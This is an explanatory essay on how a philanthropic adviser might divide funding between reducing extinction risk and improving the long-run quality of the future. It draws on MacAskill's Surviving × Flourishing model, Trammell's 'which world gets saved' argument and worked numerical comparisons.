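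Programme B could change that answer. If its assemblies and universities raised later people's accuracy from 60% to 80%, waiting would be worth 0.2 more than committing now, before subtracting any loss from delay. So the adviser should fund the institutions as well as the pause, and check every decade or so whether people are using the time to learn.

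## Dividing effort between survival and the quality of the future

The adviser can't fully fund both Programme A, which makes survival more likely, and Programme B, which should make the future better if humanity survives. To divide her money between them, she has to measure both on one scale.

### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, splits the value of the future into two factors. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if it does. Extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, so

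expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Phil Trammell, counts a future as a near-total loss only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent world dictatorship worth 2 points out of 100 therefore counts as survival with very low Flourishing, though Greaves would call it an existential catastrophe. Most kinds of value lock-in also fall under Flourishing in this model.

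The model treats the dangers after 2100 as fixed. If humanity has a one-in-ten chance of getting through them, A and B are each worth a tenth of what they would be if survival were certain. So whether we live in a time of perils changes the value of both programmes but not their ranking.

MacAskill illustrates the model with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the quality of the future without reducing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

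With S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]

This ratio is above 1 whenever S is higher than F. It is 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, and 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched his series, MacAskill warns that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. One reader replied that, given how hard it may be to control advanced AI, nobody can defend putting the risk below 10%. But if F is 10%, the ratio is still 9 at a 50% risk of catastrophe, and it falls to 1 only at a 90% risk.

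### Why the larger problem may not deserve the money

The ratio of 36 compares completely solving one problem with completely solving the other, but neither is an option for the adviser. She also needs to know how *neglected* each problem is (how little other people are doing about it) and how *tractable* it is (how much progress extra work would bring).

People already have strong reasons to want to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. They spend far less than that, though they might spend much more once the dangers become obvious. But hardly anyone would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake in a thousand years. Forethought guesses that improving the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

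MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two causes have roughly similar priority. A single charity can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but deciding how countries should divide up outer space, or what rights digital minds should have, takes laws and often treaties, and people who benefit from a bad arrangement will defend it. The work may also take so long to have an effect that others will already have made the important decisions.

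There are some grounds for optimism. If each doubling of effort solves another 10% of a typical problem, solving 10% of a problem a tenth as tractable takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort. Forethought thinks few problems that look solvable are much less tractable than this. MacAskill and Trammell also recall doubting early on that anyone could do useful work on the risk of AI taking power from humanity, and they now think they were wrong.

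Forethought guesses that quality is also 10 to 100 times less tractable, which would roughly cancel out its greater neglectedness, but the two may not cancel. If quality is 10 times more neglected but 100 times less tractable, the ratio of 36 falls to 3.6. If it is 100 times more neglected but only 10 times less tractable, the ratio rises to 360.

Programme B's effects would also have to last. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they could, because this century might lock in values and institutions. Flourishing is averaged over the whole future, so if humanity lasts a million years, a ten-point improvement that disappears after a thousand years adds only 0.01 points.

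### Testing the 10% figure

A future scores 10% if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Such a future needn't be miserable. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war and very little suffering, even among animals. Most people would surely take a guarantee of this over the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill share that intuition but argue that we should resist it.

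They think a single error could make such a world lose most of its possible value without anyone noticing. Suppose digital minds come to outnumber people. If people own them like any other software, a vast population may live much worse than it could have. If the digital minds get full rights, including the vote, they will soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. Neither policy is safe on every reasonable moral view. The same is true of many other choices, such as how many people there should be and how much suffering to accept for the sake of freedom.

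Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the *product* of factors like these, so that one low score drags down the whole. Chronic pain can do the same to a life that is otherwise going well. In their toy model, each factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only 0.5^5, or about 0.03, while the best future in a thousand is worth 0.48. The same calculation for other numbers of factors gives:

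| Factors that have to go well | Average future | Best future in a thousand | Average as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% |

So a Flourishing of 10% corresponds to about four independent things having to go right. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether they are independent. A society with good judgement might get most of them right together. If five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03, even though the average for each factor would be the same.

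In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the essay, Carl Shulman raised a difficulty with using this model to argue for programmes like B. If many factors have to go right, fixing one leaves the others wrong. With five factors at 0.5, perfecting one raises the value of the future from 0.03 to 0.06. If the other four were already perfect, it would raise the value from 0.5 to 1, a gain 16 times as large. Shulman concludes that most of the value lies in worlds where people tend to get things right, and that it is better to protect such a world from threats such as a permanent dictatorship than to tinker with a fragile one. MacAskill replied that this is true if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five.

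Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on listing possible errors. On an *unbounded* view, such as the total view, there is no limit to how good a future can be, and twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. Even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On a *bounded* view, value has an upper limit, and a much smaller civilisation might get close to it.

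They think most bounded views are just as demanding in practice. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad.

Suppose *x* common-sense utopias, each around one star, are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so that one scores 0.5 and a hundred score 0.99. We could score misery separately, using the same formula with a minus sign. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would then score almost 1 for its good parts and −0.5 for one star system's worth of misery, so that one system would halve the value of the future. Alternatively, we could subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula. One miserable star system would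 then make no noticeable difference, and great futures would be fairly easy to reach. But if a million galaxies of bliss exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, adding one utopia around a single star would raise the score from 0 to 0.5, which is hard to believe.

Every view has some consequence that is hard to believe, so an adviser may reasonably keep some confidence in views that score a common-sense utopia highly. Suppose she puts one-third of her confidence in an unbounded view that scores this utopia at 0.0001, and two-thirds in bounded views that score it at 0.8. The average score, weighted by her confidence, is about 0.53. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method assumes the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view. In about the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times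 larger than people had thought. On this method, the discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Methods that avoid this result give the unbounded view more influence, but there is no agreed way to choose among them.

Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, describes some other ways to be optimistic. Someone might care mainly about her own part of the future and want the rest only to avoid atrocities. Or the things she values might be easy for other people to provide, so she could get them by trade. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they look, though he doesn't think they are hopeless. He also warns against imagining a low-scoring future as barren, since a world that achieved a hundred-thousandth of what was possible could still contain far more joy than ours.

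The 10% figure is reasonable for someone who thinks that value keeps growing with resources and that several separate things have to go right. Someone whose moral view sets a low upper limit on value could just as reasonably say 50%.

### Which worlds a rescue saves

Even if surviving worlds score 10% on average, the worlds that Programme A saves may score less. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, imagines that we don't know whether human violence will die out or people will always return to torture and world war. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world. Nuclear war is more likely in the violent kind, so preventing it disproportionately saves violent worlds. If their futures would be bad enough, someone might prioritise preventing asteroid impacts and oppose efforts to prevent nuclear war.

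Forethought illustrates the point with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a Flourishing of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a badly run one has a Flourishing of 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% and 20%. If a programme prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that it did so in a badly run world is 38/(38 + 2), or 95%. The expected Flourishing of the rescued world is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. (Strictly, the worlds that survive unaided average 12%, because well-run worlds survive more often, so the drop is a little larger than it looks.)

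How far this applies to A depends on what A prevents. A reader pointed out to Trammell that people behave differently in different situations, so one leader's decision to start a war is weak evidence of how humanity will behave in the long run. Another noted that many catastrophes would be accidents. Worlds at risk of catastrophe could even be better than average. A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that competition between scientists, companies and countries increases the risk from AI but has also driven much of human progress, and that a world under a single power might be safer but worse. MacAskill accepted much of the history but doubted that we can learn much from it about the future.

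Trammell's argument is a good reason to give A less credit when it works by restraining hostile or reckless people, though the 1.9% comes from invented figures. The argument also slightly favours B. He notes that a programme to widen people's moral concern would reduce wars only if it succeeded, so the worlds it saved would tend to be good ones.

### If the future might be bad

So far, Flourishing has been above zero, but an average of 10% can include some terrible futures. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 30% chance of a future worth +0.5, a 10% chance of one worth −0.5, and a 60% chance of one worth about nothing. The average is 0.15 − 0.05, or +0.10. If the adviser thinks bad things count three times as much as good ones, the average falls to zero. If they count four times as much, it is 0.15 − 0.20, or −0.05, and on these figures survival makes the long-run future worse.

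A weight of four is at the low end of the range MacAskill suggests in draft work. He estimates that, given uncertainty about morality, bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. He still tends to favour work on good futures, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. With a weight of ten, survival is good in expectation only if good futures are more than ten times as likely as equally large bad ones.

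Value change could produce the bad futures. A reader of the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that if our descendants can redesign themselves and their children, they will be so unlike us that we should expect their future to be neutral. That may be right if they only lose interest in what we care about. They would then create little that we consider good but might not create much that we consider bad, so the average would move towards zero. This would weaken the case for survival without reversing it. For the average to become negative, our descendants would have to want others to suffer, or not mind suffering that served their purposes, as most people today don't much mind what happens to farmed chickens.

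The answer also depends on the standard we use to value the future. Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who think a great future would have to be radically different, even in its values. Someone in the second group could welcome successors whose values she found strange if she trusted the process that produced them. The adviser could welcome them too, as long as they were free to question their values.

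Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that survival is still worth promoting. Most of people's preferences about how others should live are kind, so our descendants will probably use their power to promote welfare more than misery. If humans died out, other beings might settle space and behave worse. Humanity might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Work to prevent extinction also often helps countries cooperate and reduces the risk of smaller disasters.

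Some people who give priority to preventing suffering reply that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. They point out that the total view can prefer a world with billions of people in torment to one where everybody is blissfully happy, as long as the first also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. They also doubt that kind preferences are enough. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering that humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Good intentions will also often fail if a good future needs many things to go right and carelessness is enough to produce a bad one.

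Other writers stress how little anyone knows. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, sets out the main uncertainties. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to have little or no idea whether the long-run future will be good on balance.

One argument for survival is meant to work despite this ignorance. It holds that survivors can correct their mistakes, while extinction is permanent. In the example with a weight of four, the average becomes positive again if later people would turn more than a quarter of the bad futures into neutral ones. But the worst futures are probably those in which the people in power either profit from the suffering or don't care about it, and such people are the least likely to correct anything. Also, if the adviser already allowed for later corrections when she put the chance of a bad future at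 10%, allowing for them again would count them twice.

A negative average is a reason to spend money on preventing bad futures. It wouldn't justify trying to cause extinction, which would mean killing people who have every right to live, and a failed attempt could leave the survivors in a more brutal world. Programme B could gain its one point by raising the chance of a good future from 30% to 32%, or by cutting the chance of a bad one from 10% to 8%. If good and bad futures have equal weight, these changes are equally good. If bad futures count four times as much, cutting their chance is worth four points.

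### Comparing the three programmes

With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, Programme A adds 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. Programme B adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, if it raises quality by one point. If A and B cost the same, B is better when its chance of success is above 25%. Programme C's original charter lowers expected quality by 0.4 points at the adviser's 60% confidence, so it subtracts 0.8 × 0.004, or about 0.003.

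The comparison between A and B changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of A | Value of B if it succeeds | Chance of success B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.002 | 0.008 | 25% |
| Chance of survival is 50% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 40% |
| Flourishing is 40% | 0.008 | 0.008 | 100% |
| Flourishing is 1% | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 2.5% |
| Worlds that A saves score 1.9% | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 5% |
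| B's effect lasts for a tenth of the future | 0.002 | 0.0008 | B can't beat A |
| Bads count four times as much | −0.001 | 0.008 or more | Any |

The adviser earlier scored a future run on today's values at 40 out of 100. If she expects a future that good, A is at least as good as B even when B is certain to succeed. A is also better if B's effects fade. B is much better if the future will probably fall far short of what is possible, or has a serious chance of being bad. So before she funds B, she should ask its supporters why they expect its effects to last.

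C is very sensitive to her confidence in the value it would protect. It does harm below 67%, but at 71% it beats A. Since she can't measure her confidence to within four points, she shouldn't rely on the difference. A charter with a sunset clause, which gained 0.2 points at 60% confidence, would add 0.0016, nearly as much as A and with much less to lose.

She can divide the money between the two programmes. The best opportunities usually come first, so suppose that half the money achieves 70% of either programme's full effect. If B has a 25% chance of success, spending everything on either programme is worth 0.002, but dividing the money equally is worth 0.0028. With these figures, an equal division is better than funding either programme alone whenever B's chance is between about 11% and 58%. Her estimate of that chance is likely to be rough, so she has good reason to fund both.

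### For a planner who rejects the total view

A planner who sees no value in creating happy people can't use this scale, because the scale counts extinction as the loss of every later life. She can still value A for the 160 million living people it would save in expectation, and *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* suggests that even fairly small reductions in risk could be highly cost-effective on these grounds. At $4,000 per life, which Greaves and MacAskill use for bednets, A would be worth up to $640 billion. That estimate doesn't depend on what later generations will value or how good their future will be.

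B is harder for her to justify. On a strict person-affecting view, B counts only for what it does for people who already exist or would exist anyway, so she should fund A unless B does enough for them. If she accepts that of two equally large populations the better-off one is better, the better lives B would lead to in 2500 also count, but she has to decide how to weigh them against lives saved now.

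She might also think that miserable lives make the world worse but happy ones don't make it better. In that case, survival has a long-run downside to weigh against the lives A would save, and she should combine A with a version of B aimed only at preventing the worst futures.
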